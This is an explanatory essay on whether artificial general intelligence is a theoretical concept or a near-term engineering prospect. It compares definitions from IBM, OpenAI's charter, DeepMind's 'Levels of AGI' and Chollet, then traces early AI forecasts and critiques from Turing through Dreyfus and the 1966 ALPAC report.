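# Artificial General Intelligence: Theoretical Concept or Near-Term Engineering Prospect?

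## What AGI means, and what is meant by calling it theoretical

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the idea of a machine that can do the whole range of intellectual work that people can do. Its usual opposite is narrow AI, such as a chess program, which performs well only in the domain it was built or trained for. People disagree about nearly everything else, including whether AGI already exists. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, suggested that AGI had arrived or was imminent with its new model Astra. IBM still describes AGI as hypothetical.

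IBM has published differing accounts of AGI. The best-known wording comes from an undated, unsigned web page, *What is strong AI?* *What is strong AI?* states that AGI "only exists today as a theoretical concept versus a tangible reality". It mentions GPT-3, a language model from 2020, as a recent release, so the text probably dates from about then. It also treats "strong AI" and AGI as synonyms and includes self-awareness in the definition.

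Bergmann and Downie (2024), in *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, a page that IBM last updated on 14 July 2026, call AGI a "hypothetical stage" at which a machine could match or exceed human cognitive abilities in any task. They distinguish it from strong AI, the philosopher John Searle's term for a machine that really has a mind. They define AGI by what the machine can do, and write that it is unsettled whether AGI would need self-awareness. Separating the two concepts is a real improvement, because if AGI had to be conscious, no record of a machine's performance could establish that it had been achieved.

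Bergmann and Downie say that today's large language models do not count as AGI. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that engineers train to predict text and then train further to follow instructions and carry out tasks. A neural network is a mathematical system of many simple connected units, and training adjusts the strength of the connections until the outputs improve. Bergmann and Downie's page is dated 2026, but its main example of an LLM's limits is GPT-4, which came out in 2023.

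IBM does not call AGI impossible either. Bergmann and Downie write that nearly all experts think it will be possible by the end of the century, and that some expect it far sooner. The surveys they cite asked researchers when the chance of human-level machine intelligence would reach 50%. The answers are decent evidence that the expectation is widespread, but weaker evidence that nearly all experts share it.

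### What "theoretical" can mean

In its weakest sense, calling AGI theoretical means only that no such system exists today. Powered flight was theoretical in this sense in 1902. The claim implies nothing about how hard AGI is to build or how far off it is, and it could suddenly become false. Whether it is true now depends on the definition of AGI.

Calling AGI theoretical can also mean that it has no agreed definition or test. Bergmann and Downie write that without a consensus on what would qualify, there is no agreed way to know when AGI has arrived. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind write in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) that the field has no clear framework for measuring progress. Researchers usually measure it with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The paper finds large gaps in what existing benchmarks cover, notably attention, learning,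 social cognition and metacognition (a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking). Many good benchmarks are also fully public, so a model may have been trained on the answers.

Better tests might not settle whether a system is AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) uses five families of definition to assess the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held only under a definition based on task performance. It did not hold under three others, and it could not be judged under an economic definition without evidence that machines were replacing labour. The study is limited because one person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, using sources from 2024 and 2025, but it still shows that two people can agree on everything a system does and disagree on whether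 it is AGI.

"Theoretical" can also mean that no known method leads to AGI. IBM uses the word but makes a weaker claim. Bergmann and Downie report that there is no consensus on how to reach AGI, and they describe three broad routes: copying the brain in software, inventing a new architecture, and combining existing narrow systems. They add that most researchers think more is needed, such as reliable reasoning, long-term memory, real-world understanding and autonomous learning. Someone can believe that current methods will fail and still expect another approach to succeed. Yann LeCun, for years Meta's chief AI scientist, has argued that training on language alone will never produce human-like intelligence, and has proposed a different design that he thinks could.

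The remaining claim, that AGI is impossible in principle, is far stronger than the others and needs its own argument. The older IBM page gives a poor one. It says that people who think strong AI cannot be developed are correct until somebody explicitly defines measures of success such as intelligence and understanding. But somebody could build strong AI without those definitions, even if nobody could prove that it qualified.

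Searle's Chinese Room, from 1980, is a more serious argument. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and uses a rulebook to match symbols, passing out correct Chinese answers to Chinese questions. He understands none of it, and Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding. Even if he is right, the answers are still correct, so the argument counts against strong AI but leaves open the possibility of a machine that does all of a person's intellectual work without understanding any of it.

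In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) makes a narrower and more credible impossibility claim, arguing that "universal" intelligence is an unsound goal. He starts from the No Free Lunch theorem, under which any two problem-solving procedures perform equally well on average across all possible problems. A procedure can therefore beat chance only by fitting some problems better than others. This is also true of human intelligence, since people are good at finding short routes on a flat map but bad at finding the longest route on the same map or at anything in four dimensions. But Chollet also says that human-like AI may well be possible in theory, and that nothing makes human efficiency an upper limit.

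### What would make AGI an engineering prospect

The phrase "engineering prospect" is also ambiguous. In the strong sense, the method for building AGI is already known, and researchers only need more computing power, data, and money. In the weaker sense, nobody has the complete method, but researchers have identified the remaining problems and are solving them.

The weaker version is hard to check. *Getting ready for artificial general intelligence with examples*, another IBM article, by Mucci and Stryker, calls AGI theoretical and then lists seven skills it would need: visual perception, audio perception, fine motor skills, problem-solving, navigation, creativity, and social and emotional engagement. Reasoning appears in some form both here and among the four missing capabilities in Bergmann and Downie, but hardly anything else does. If two pairs of writers at one company differ this much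 on what is missing, it is hard to be confident that anyone has the full list.

*A Definition of AGI* (2025) divides general intelligence into ten cognitive domains and adapts human psychological tests to score AI systems on them. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, with long-term memory storage as an especially severe weakness. This is measured progress on identified problems, which is what the weaker version requires, but it is not evidence that the methods behind the last 30 points will also deliver the remaining 43.

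Several of these positions are compatible, though the public debate tends to obscure this. IBM can be right that no AGI exists while a laboratory is right that it has only engineering left to do. But the claim that no known method leads to AGI contradicts the claim that the known method needs only more resources. Someone who holds that no complete method is known can still accept the weaker engineering claim, provided that the open problems are the ones on the list.

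### Three definitions

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems" that do better than people at most economically valuable work. The charter dates from 2018, according to METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. The standard is demanding because the system must work largely by itself and must outperform people, not just equal them, across most work of economic value, which read literally includes nursing and plumbing.

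In "Levels of AGI", a Google DeepMind paper, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) doubt that OpenAI's charter meant to include physical work, since the company had closed its robotics division in 2021. They also object to the charter's use of economic value, because some parts of intelligence, such as emotional intelligence, have no clear price. The wording also implies that a system must be deployed to count as AGI, so a capable system barred by law from a profession could not produce the economic value it would need to qualify.

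The definition has mattered in practice because OpenAI promises in the charter to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI before it does. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. This makes the company's growing vagueness about AGI awkward. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2024 that he no longer thought of AGI as "like a moment in time", as quoted in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*. The new company principles he published in 2026 give AGI less prominence, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

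Morris and colleagues use two scales instead of a single threshold. The first is generality, or breadth, which classes a system as either narrow or general. The second is performance, or depth, which has six levels. Level 0 is software that is not AI. Level 1, "Emerging", means equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. Levels 2 to 4, "Competent", "Expert" and "Exceptional", mean reaching at least the 50th, 90th and 99th percentile of skilled adults. Level 5, "Superhuman", means better than every human. "Skilled" means having the skill the task requires, so for writing English, the percentiles include only adults fluent in English.

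Morris and colleagues rate a general system by the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks, so brilliance at a few does not raise its rating. The system must be able to learn new skills, but it does not have to perform physical tasks. The rating depends on what the system can do, whether or not anyone deploys it. The researchers think that "Competent AGI" matches most earlier ideas of AGI, and they put the definition in OpenAI's charter nearer "Exceptional AGI", two levels higher.

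The scheme is clearer about depth than about breadth. Morris and colleagues do not specify which tasks make up generality or what share of them a system must pass, and they propose no benchmark. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, use five grades of generality. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they consider "narrow or general" too crude a choice. The human comparison group has also changed. Burnell and colleagues, who include Morris, now propose comparing machines with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. For many skills, the median performance of that group must be well below the median for people who practise the skill.

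The third definition, from Chollet, treats intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill. If two systems have similar built-in knowledge and get the same amount of practice on tasks that neither could have known in advance, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent by this measure.

His formal version separates the learner from the "skill program" it generates, which responds to situations drawn from a task. A scoring function returns a score and some feedback, the learner revises itself, and the cycle repeats. In the evaluation phase that follows, the final skill program responds to new situations and the learner can no longer intervene. Intelligence is a property of the learner, and it is higher when the learner needed less prior knowledge and less experience, and when the new situations differed more from the practice ones.

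This approach does not measure skill alone, because developers can produce skill at a task by supplying enough data. Chollet's example is a lookup table that stores a good move for each of a vast number of game situations and, in a new situation, uses the move for the nearest stored one. With unlimited data, such a table could master any video game, but it would be useless at everything else. On this approach, an AGI is a system that can learn any new task within the human range about as efficiently as a person does. The human-level threshold is an adaptation of Chollet's view, since he treats general intelligence as a spectrum.

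### A calculator, a chess engine and an LLM agent

An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a code editor. Here is how an LLM agent of 2026 compares with two older machines.

| | OpenAI's charter | Levels of AGI | Learning as efficiently as a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pocket calculator | Not AGI | Level 0, narrow | Not AGI; it learns nothing |
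| Chess engine | Not AGI | Level 4 or 5, narrow | Not AGI; its skill stays in chess |
| LLM agent, 2026 | Undecided without evidence from most kinds of work | General; at least Level 1, higher levels in dispute | Not established, despite a large recent gain |

A calculator is better at arithmetic than any person, so if it were ranked only by percentile of human performance, it would be a Level 5 narrow system. Morris and colleagues put it at Level 0 because they do not class it as AI.

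"Levels of AGI" classes two chess programs as narrow AI, rating IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, as "Exceptional" and the later Stockfish as "Superhuman". On Chollet's account, neither rating shows that the machine has any intelligence, because a person who plays chess well must have learned it and could have used the same ability to learn other things. Deep Blue's designers put the chess knowledge in themselves, and the program was of no use beyond similar board games.

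The LLM agent is the hard case. Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term AGI, told Musser that Astra does only what he could do himself, but faster. He meant this as a reservation, but under the charter, doing the same work faster arguably counts as outperforming people. The main difficulty in applying the charter is the word "most", which requires evidence from across the economy.

On the Levels scale, Morris and colleagues rated the chatbots of 2023 "Emerging AGI", judging them competent at short essays and simple code but weaker at mathematics and factual accuracy. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel report the same rating for systems of about 2024. There is no agreed benchmark, so any newer rating is a judgement. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* made one after Astra's release. Its "competent AGI" works within a specific domain under close supervision, which falls well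 short of the scale's "Competent" on most cognitive tasks. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, counts only breadth and says that AGI arrived with the first language models.

The best evidence on learning comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games in the series that Chollet began. Frontier models had been scoring about 1%. Forrester reports that Astra scored 62.7% and wrote its own software libraries during play to handle the games. The score comes from a run with the harness of ARC Prize, which organises the benchmark. A harness is the software that supplies a model's inputs, memory and tools during a test.

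That is a large gain on the kind of task Chollet had in mind, but the score alone does not meet his definition, which also requires accounting for what the system knew beforehand. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not need to devour the entire internet. People come to the same games having read almost none of it. Under Chollet's definition, the system's reading is either prior knowledge or experience, and both count against its efficiency.

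## 1950 to 1969: why the founders expected human-level machines within a generation

The best-known early forecast about thinking machines came from the mathematician Alan Turing. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) described an "imitation game", now called the Turing test, in which an interrogator types questions to a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing believed that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70 per cent chance of being right after five minutes.

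Turing's forecast required only a 30 per cent chance of fooling the interrogator, though people sometimes misreport it as 70 per cent, as the roboticist Rodney Brooks does in *The Origins of “Artificial Intelligence”* (2018). The forecast was a much smaller claim than AGI, since five minutes of conversation covers very little of what people can do. Turing hoped that machines would eventually compete with people in all purely intellectual fields, but he gave no date for that. No program reached the 30 per cent mark by 2000, though language models did in the 2020s.

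Turing began with storage. Estimates of the brain's capacity ran from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits. He favoured the low end, supposed that most of that capacity held visual impressions, and guessed that 10⁹ digits would be enough for the imitation game. Engineers could already build a store of 10⁷ digits. Speed looked even less of a problem, because the parts of a computer that corresponded to nerve cells worked about a thousand times faster. The remaining task was programming. Turing could write about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working steadily for fifty years might produce the required 10⁹ or so, if they discarded nothing.

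Turing hoped to save time by writing a program that simulated a child's mind and then educating it. This would save work only if a child's brain contained so little mechanism that something like it would be easy to program. He had tried teaching one simple "child machine" by reward and punishment, but did not consider the experiment a real success.

Turing admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his view, and he offered the forecast as a conjecture that might suggest useful research. His friend Robin Gandy, quoted in Jack Copeland's introduction to Turing's paper, thought Turing meant the paper less as philosophy than as propaganda, to make people take computers seriously as more than calculating engines.

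The phrase "artificial intelligence" came five years later, in a proposal for a 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College. John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon based the proposal on the conjecture that every feature of intelligence could in principle be "so precisely described that a machine can be made to simulate it". The conjecture set no date for achieving this. They conceded that computers might still be too slow and too small to simulate many of the brain's higher functions, but thought the major obstacle was that nobody knew how to write programs that made full use of the machines they had. Brooks points out that only a handful of digital computers existed at the time, none with more than a few tens of kilobytes of memory.

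If programming was the obstacle to human-level machines, every program that did something clever was evidence that researchers were overcoming it. Several such programs appeared within a few years.

### What the early programs did

Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw wrote the Logic Theorist in 1955 and 1956. The program searched for proofs in the logic of *Principia Mathematica*, the treatise in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from a few axioms. It started from the theorem and worked backwards. A computer could in theory generate every valid proof in turn until one ended in the right theorem, but there were far too many possibilities for this to be practical.

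The Logic Theorist first tried substitution, replacing the variables in an axiom or an earlier theorem to see whether the result matched the target. One early target was "if *p* implies not-*p*, then not-*p*". *Principia* has an axiom that "if *A* or *A*, then *A*". Replacing *A* with not-*p* gives "if not-*p* or not-*p*, then not-*p*". *Principia* defines "*p* implies *q*" as "not-*p* or *q*", so the first half is equivalent to "*p* implies not-*p*", which completes the proof.

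When substitution failed, the program looked for an easier problem whose solution would also solve the original. To prove *B*, it looked for a known result that *A* implies *B* and then tried to prove *A*. To prove that *A* implies *C*, it looked for a known result that *A* implies *B* and then tried to prove that *B* implies *C*. Each new problem went on a list, and the program tried substitution on each in turn. Rules of thumb like these, which usually shorten a search but do not guarantee an answer, are called heuristics.

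Newell, Shaw and Simon gave the Logic Theorist the first 52 theorems of the second chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, and it proved 38 of them, about half in under a minute each. One of its proofs was shorter than Whitehead and Russell's. This was good evidence that a machine could do work that people had thought needed insight. But the program worked only on problems that somebody had already put into logical notation, with a short list of permitted moves.

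Their next program, the General Problem Solver (GPS) of the late 1950s, was meant to handle problems outside logic as well. It used means-ends analysis. The program compared the present situation with the goal, picked the most important difference, and chose an action to reduce it. If something blocked that action, removing the block became a new goal. The Tower of Hanoi puzzle shows how this works. Three discs, large, medium and small, are stacked on the left of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to the right peg one disc at a time, never putting a disc on a smaller one.

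1. All three discs are in the wrong place. The programmer has ranked the differences by size of disc, so the program starts with the large one and selects the action "move the large disc to the right peg".
2. The other two discs are on top of it. They have to go to the middle peg, because the right one must be free, so the program sets a new goal of moving the medium disc to the middle.
3. The small disc blocks that move as well. The program sets a further goal of getting it out of the way, and since the middle peg must stay free for the medium disc, the small disc goes to the right.
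4. The program returns to the goal it had put aside and moves the medium disc to the middle.
5. It returns to the large disc, but the small one now occupies the right peg. The program moves the small disc onto the medium one, and then the large disc to the right.
6. It compares the situation with the goal again. The medium disc is now the largest one out of place, so the program moves the small disc to the left, the medium disc to the right, and finally the small disc on top. The puzzle has taken seven moves.

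Given different objects, actions and differences, the same loop could work on logic or algebra instead of discs, and by 1969 George Ernst and Newell had applied GPS to eleven kinds of problem. No earlier program had been that general. But a person still had to translate each problem into the program's terms and decide which differences mattered most, and in the Tower of Hanoi, seeing that the largest disc comes first is most of the solution.

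Other programs learned, including one that Arthur Samuel of IBM wrote to play checkers (draughts). It looked several moves ahead and scored the positions it found. The score was a weighted sum of features Samuel had chosen, such as the balance of pieces, and the program adjusted the weights as it played. Samuel reported in 1959 that a program could learn in eight or ten hours of play to beat the person who wrote it.

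Vision was a harder case. Burck (1964), in *Will the Computer Outwit Man?*, quoted Oliver Selfridge and Ulric Neisser's explanation that people often recognise a pattern without knowing how, so they cannot write down the rule for a machine. Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron offered a way round this. In his Mark 1 machine, built at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, random wiring joined light sensors to a layer of "association units", and adjustable weights joined those units to the output. The machine changed the weights after a wrong answer. It learned to tell simple shapes and letters apart, and Rosenblatt proved that the procedure would find correct weights whenever they existed, though the proof did not show which problems had them.

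In 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider noted in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* that Herbert Gelernter's geometry program proved theorems at about the pace of Brooklyn high-school students and made similar errors. He thought several programs could rival people "in restricted areas", and that machines would eventually outdo the brain at most of what seemed exclusively human.

### The predictions and what became of them

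Simon and Newell made the most famous forecasts of the period in a talk Simon gave in 1957, which *Operations Research* printed in 1958 (the blog Conversable Economist reproduces long extracts). They distinguished well-structured problems, which people can state in numbers and solve by a known procedure, from ill-structured ones, such as drafting a sick-leave policy, where the goal is vague or no procedure exists. Computers had so far handled only the first kind. Simon and Newell claimed that heuristics now let computers tackle the second, though they warned that successful examples were "still very few". Simon said that there were now machines "that think, that learn, and that create", and that "in a visible future" the range of problems they could handle would match the range of the human mind.

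He gave no date for that, but he made four narrower predictions, all to come true within ten years, by 1967.

The first prediction was that a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in a six-game match in 1997, thirty years late. That autumn, Sullivan (1997) noted in a mailing-list message, *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, that no major chess organisation had recognised the match as a title match, but that Kasparov was widely considered the best human player.

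Simon and Newell also predicted that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem. The nearest match Sullivan could think of came in 1996, 29 years after their deadline, when a program at Argonne National Laboratory solved the Robbins problem, an algebra question that a mathematician had posed in the 1930s. This met half the prediction, since the program found the proof but did not come up with the question.

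The third prediction was that a computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. It must have looked the safest, because the ILLIAC computer at the University of Illinois was already composing, and a judge whom Simon considered competent had told him that the results were aesthetically interesting. Forty years later, Sullivan could not name a success. David Cope's program Experiments in Musical Intelligence, which imitated Bach and Chopin, might count as one, but critics disagreed about it.

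The last prediction was that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of statements about what such programs are like. This had clearly not happened by 1967. Theories are hard to count in such a varied field, and computer models of thought did become influential, as Sullivan says, but they could be influential without most theories taking that form.

In 1960 Simon went further, writing that machines "will be capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man ...". Sources disagree about the date. *Herbert A. Simon*, an entry in AGIRecord's online catalogue of AI predictions, dates the sentence to 1965 and cites Simon's book *The Shape of Automation*. But *This week in The History of AI* places it in *The New Science of Management Decision*, which *What Simon Says* (Heukelom, 2007) dates to 1960. The 1965 book reprinted older material, so the sentence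 was first printed in 1960 and the twenty years ended in 1980, not in 1985 as AGIRecord has it.

Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed early AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy Project, also dates the sentence to 1960, and doubts that Simon meant human-level AI at all. In the same passage, Simon says that people would keep a comparative advantage in work such as driving earth-moving equipment, some problem-solving, and face-to-face services. That is a good reason not to quote the sentence alone, but I think it changes its meaning less than Muehlhauser suggests.

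Comparative advantage determines who does which job when one party could do them all. The passage therefore limits which jobs Simon expected machines to be used for, but it doesn't change his claim about what they would be able to do.

Minsky was less precise about dates. In 1961, aged 33, he said that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". He was more confident in a 1967 book, where he wrote that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm" and that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". If a generation is 25 or 30 years, that forecast failed in the 1990s.

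Minsky is often credited with a still bolder prediction, which Brad Darrach reported in *Life* magazine in 1970, that a machine would have the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and there is good reason to doubt Darrach, who called Turing "Ronald" and described the robot Shakey as nearly ready to explore the moon when it could barely manage a straight corridor. Minsky later recalled sharing McCarthy's view that an intelligent system might take anywhere from four to four hundred years, but Muehlhauser found no record of either man saying anything like this before 1977. It is therefore uncertain what Minsky expected in 1970, and the *Life* quotation is poor evidence for it.

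### Was everyone optimistic?

Muehlhauser puts the peak of AI hype between 1956 and 1973, and finds that some of the founders expected human-level machines within a few decades. One of them, the statistician I. J. Good, guessed in 1962 that a machine that could design better machines and set off an explosive growth in science would arrive in 1978. By 1970 he had moved his date for an "ultraintelligent machine" to about 1994, give or take ten years.

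Most early publications on AI contain no forecast, and people who expected slow progress had less reason to write one down. The surviving forecasts therefore probably make the field look more hopeful than it was. Brooks, who joined the field later, says researchers in the 1950s and 1960s did not think human-level intelligence was close.

Some well-placed people openly doubted that human-level machines would arrive within a generation. At a panel discussion in 1961, John Pierce of Bell Labs described the limits of existing programs. McCarthy told him that his picture was static and almost completely false. Minsky offered to bet that the IBM 704, a computer of the 1950s, could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. Pierce asked whether he would live long enough to see it and said he was not at all converted.

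Shannon, who had signed the Dartmouth proposal, raised the deeper objection at the same event. A computer can imitate any other machine, so if the brain is a machine, a computer with enough memory can imitate it. But the imitation may be very slow, and somebody must first describe the brain exactly. The Dartmouth conjecture was that such a description was possible in principle, but Shannon's point was that nobody could produce one. He suspected that pattern recognition and translation might need a different type of computer, in which many components worked together on each function. In 1963 he wrote that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came.

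The earliest known survey of expert opinion dates from 1972, when Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level. Of these, 27% expected it within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50. So a majority expected it within 50 years, but only about a quarter within a generation. Michie did not ask how confident they were, and some of the early hopes had already failed by 1972, so a survey in 1962 might have found more optimists. Even so, these results are hard to reconcile with the claim that the whole field thought AGI was imminent.

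### From a small domain to everything

The optimists all inferred that a program that does something hard in a small domain is a first step towards a machine that can do everything. Their favourite example was chess. Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck, whom Muehlhauser quotes, recalled that the young researchers of the 1950s and 1960s believed that whoever got to the essence of great chess would have reached the core of human thought. Good reasoned similarly about animal intelligence. He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. After that, a machine with a baby's intelligence would just take much more money, and one with Newton's would cost only a little more than the baby's.

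The inference also guided what people worked on. Computers of the time had hardly any means of sensing or acting, so researchers chose games, logic and algebra, where a person could type in the problem and read the answer. In 1963 Larry Roberts showed at MIT that a program could recover the edges of wooden blocks from a carefully lit photograph. Because this made perception look solvable in principle, others skipped the photograph and gave their programs a written description of the blocks. Brooks says simulated blocks of this kind were AI's main test bed for decades.

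This was a reasonable bet in 1960. The same computer could run any program, GPS had carried one method across several subjects, and nobody had yet tried to extend these programs and failed. But the inference holds only if the small domain contains the hard part of the large one. In each of these cases a person had already decided what counted as an object, a move and a goal, and had left everything else out. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus was attacking the inference by 1965. If he was right, the founders had solved only the part of the problem that was left after people had made those choices.

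## 1965 to 1979: the first objections and the first funding cuts

Before philosophers had much effect on AI, its programs ran into what researchers call the combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of paths to search as solutions get longer. If a program has *b* choices at each step and the solution is *d* steps away, there are *b* to the power *d* paths to search. With ten choices at each step, a three-step problem has a thousand paths and a ten-step problem has ten billion. A machine that checked a million paths a second would finish the ten-step problem in under three hours, but a fifteen-step problem would take it about 32 years. Faster hardware helps little, since a machine a thousand times faster gets only three steps further in the same time.

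The size of a search depends on the number of choices at each step as well as the number of steps. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert (1968) accepted as plausible an average of 7 legal moves in a checkers position and 30 in a chess position. At those averages, looking six moves ahead, counting both players' moves, means considering about 118,000 sequences in checkers and 729 million in chess. This helps explain why Samuel's checkers program could beat a former Connecticut champion while chess programs of the same period lost to beginners.

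Toy problems kept both *b* and *d* small. With a few blocks on a table, there are few possible moves and plans are short, so even an inefficient search finishes. A realistic problem has more objects and needs a longer plan, so *b* and *d* rise together. Giving a program more knowledge can make the search harder, because each new fact may combine with all the old ones. Ten facts make 45 pairs, and a thousand make almost half a million.

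In *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, McCarthy insisted that researchers had recognised the combinatorial explosion from the beginning and usually used heuristics to reduce it. If a heuristic halves the choices at each step from ten to five, a ten-step search shrinks from ten billion paths to about ten million. But the total still multiplies by five with every further step, and a heuristic that rules out paths will sometimes rule out the right one. McCarthy reported that chess programs usually went wrong because they had not examined a line of play, and less often because they had misjudged the position at the end of one. The best heuristics also depended on knowledge of a particular subject, so they did not carry over to other subjects.

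### What Minsky and Papert proved

Neural networks offered an alternative to search. Dreyfus and Dreyfus describe two rival schools, one that modeled intelligence on problem solving and used logic, and another that modeled it on learning and used statistics. Rosenblatt's perceptron belonged to the second. His proof had left open which problems a perceptron could learn, and in 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed in their book *Perceptrons* that for some simple tasks no correct weights exist.

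The smallest example is "exclusive or". A unit has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should switch on only when exactly one of them is 1. It multiplies the inputs by weights *w*₁ and *w*₂, adds the results, and switches on if the total exceeds a threshold *t*.

- With both inputs at 0 the total is 0 and the unit must stay off, so *t* cannot be negative.
- With one input at 1 the unit must switch on, so *w*₁ and *w*₂ must each exceed *t*.
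- With both inputs at 1 the unit must stay off, so *w*₁ + *w*₂ must not exceed *t*.

If each weight exceeds *t*, their sum exceeds 2*t*, which is at least *t*. The last condition is therefore impossible to meet, regardless of training.

Rosenblatt's machine could handle this case because one unit in its layer of fixed association units could take both inputs. Minsky and Papert's more general results concerned how much of the picture such units must cover. To tell whether the number of lit points on a grid is odd or even, a perceptron needs at least one unit that takes input from every point. To tell whether a figure is in one piece, it needs a unit that takes input from more and more points as the grid grows. A perceptron whose units each take input from only a small patch cannot do either task.

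These limits do not apply to networks with further layers of adjustable units. A network can compute exclusive or if it has an intermediate layer in which one unit detects whether at least one input is on and another detects whether both are on. The output unit then subtracts the second result from the first. But nobody had a good general method for training intermediate units from examples. Minsky and Papert suspected that extending the perceptron to many layers would be sterile, but they called this an intuitive judgement and asked for research to confirm or reject it. Many readers treated the suspicion as if it had been proved, and neural networks went out of fashion for more than a decade.

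### Dreyfus's objection

Hubert Dreyfus came to AI through his brother Stuart, a computer specialist at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. According to Brey (2001), RAND recruited Hubert to evaluate the work of Newell and Simon, who vigorously criticised his evaluation. *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965) compared AI researchers to alchemists, who had distilled quicksilver from what looked like dirt and then spent several hundred years failing to turn lead into gold.

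Dreyfus's evidence was a pattern of early success followed by stagnation. Newell, Shaw and Simon had described their chess program as good in the opening, but in 1960 it lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice. Encouraged by his geometry program, Gelernter wrote in 1959 that hardly any expert would deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years, but three years later they were not. Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman had defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal", and Dreyfus replied that by this definition the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards flight to the moon.

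To back up the joke, Dreyfus needed a reason why the existing methods had a ceiling, and he looked for one in how people play chess. He took a transcript in which a player, thinking aloud, says he notices that an opposing rook is undefended and then works through what he could do about it. Newell, Shaw and Simon themselves estimated that people consider fewer than 100 positions per move, so the player cannot have found the rook by checking every piece and every possible defender. Dreyfus called noticing the rook "zeroing in" and working through the options "counting out", and argued that programs could only count out. He doubted that the player had found the rook by counting out unconsciously, because that would not explain why he switched to slow, conscious counting halfway through.

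The difficulty is greater outside games, because nobody can list in advance everything that might matter. A program that bets on horses can use each horse's age, jockey and past performance, but occasionally the decisive fact is that the horse is allergic to goldenrod or that the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner. The program would never finish checking every such possibility, but if it ignored them it would sometimes miss the one that mattered. Dreyfus thought that people keep these possibilities at the edge of awareness without going through them, and that their skill therefore does not consist in following explicit rules.

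He left open the possibility of an intelligent machine. Because the brain is a physical device, he accepted that a digital computer could in principle solve the equations that describe it. But nobody knew those equations, and he expected solving them to take prohibitively long. He thought real progress on language and everyday problems would need "computers of an entirely different sort", and he recommended that people and computers work together until such machines existed.

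### The replies to Dreyfus

Dreyfus had written that no chess program could play even amateur chess. In 1967, Papert arranged for him to play a new program by Richard Greenblatt at MIT, and it beat him soundly. A computing newsletter printed the game with his claim underneath. Dreyfus protested, correctly, that he had been describing the programs of 1965, but he had also said that programs were probably near the limit of what they could do.

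Papert's other objections were more damaging than the game. He pointed out that people also fail to hear about the jockey's quarrel, so Dreyfus was faulting machines for a limitation that people share. He also objected that Dreyfus tended to conclude from the failure of one method that no method could work. Finally, he objected that Dreyfus judged all digital computers by the "puny machines" of the first decade, without considering what a machine with a million times the capacity might do.

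Papert turned out to be right about chess. Deep Blue beat Kasparov mainly by counting out moves, on a scale that Dreyfus had not considered. Dreyfus's horse race example is harder to dismiss. McCarthy, a critic of the argument, agreed that any problem solver must pick out the relevant information from everything it has ever experienced, and the programs of the time had no general way to do this.

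Dreyfus was also right that results in small, formal domains were poor evidence about translation or vision. He was wrong to blame the digital computer, because the trouble lay in rules that people wrote by hand. Wollowski (2024), in *Alchemy and AI*, judged that neural networks outperformed people in three of the four areas where Dreyfus had found stagnation, all except problem solving. These networks run on digital computers. Although they are software, they are otherwise fairly close to the different type of computer that Shannon had suggested and that Dreyfus cited with approval.

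### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

Machine translation was the first area where a government acted on its disappointment. In 1964 the agencies funding the research, including the US Defense Department and the CIA, had an Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) set up, chaired by John Pierce, the sceptic of the 1961 panel. The committee concluded in 1966 that there had been no machine translation of general scientific text and that "none is in immediate prospect". It defined machine translation as useful output with no human editing.

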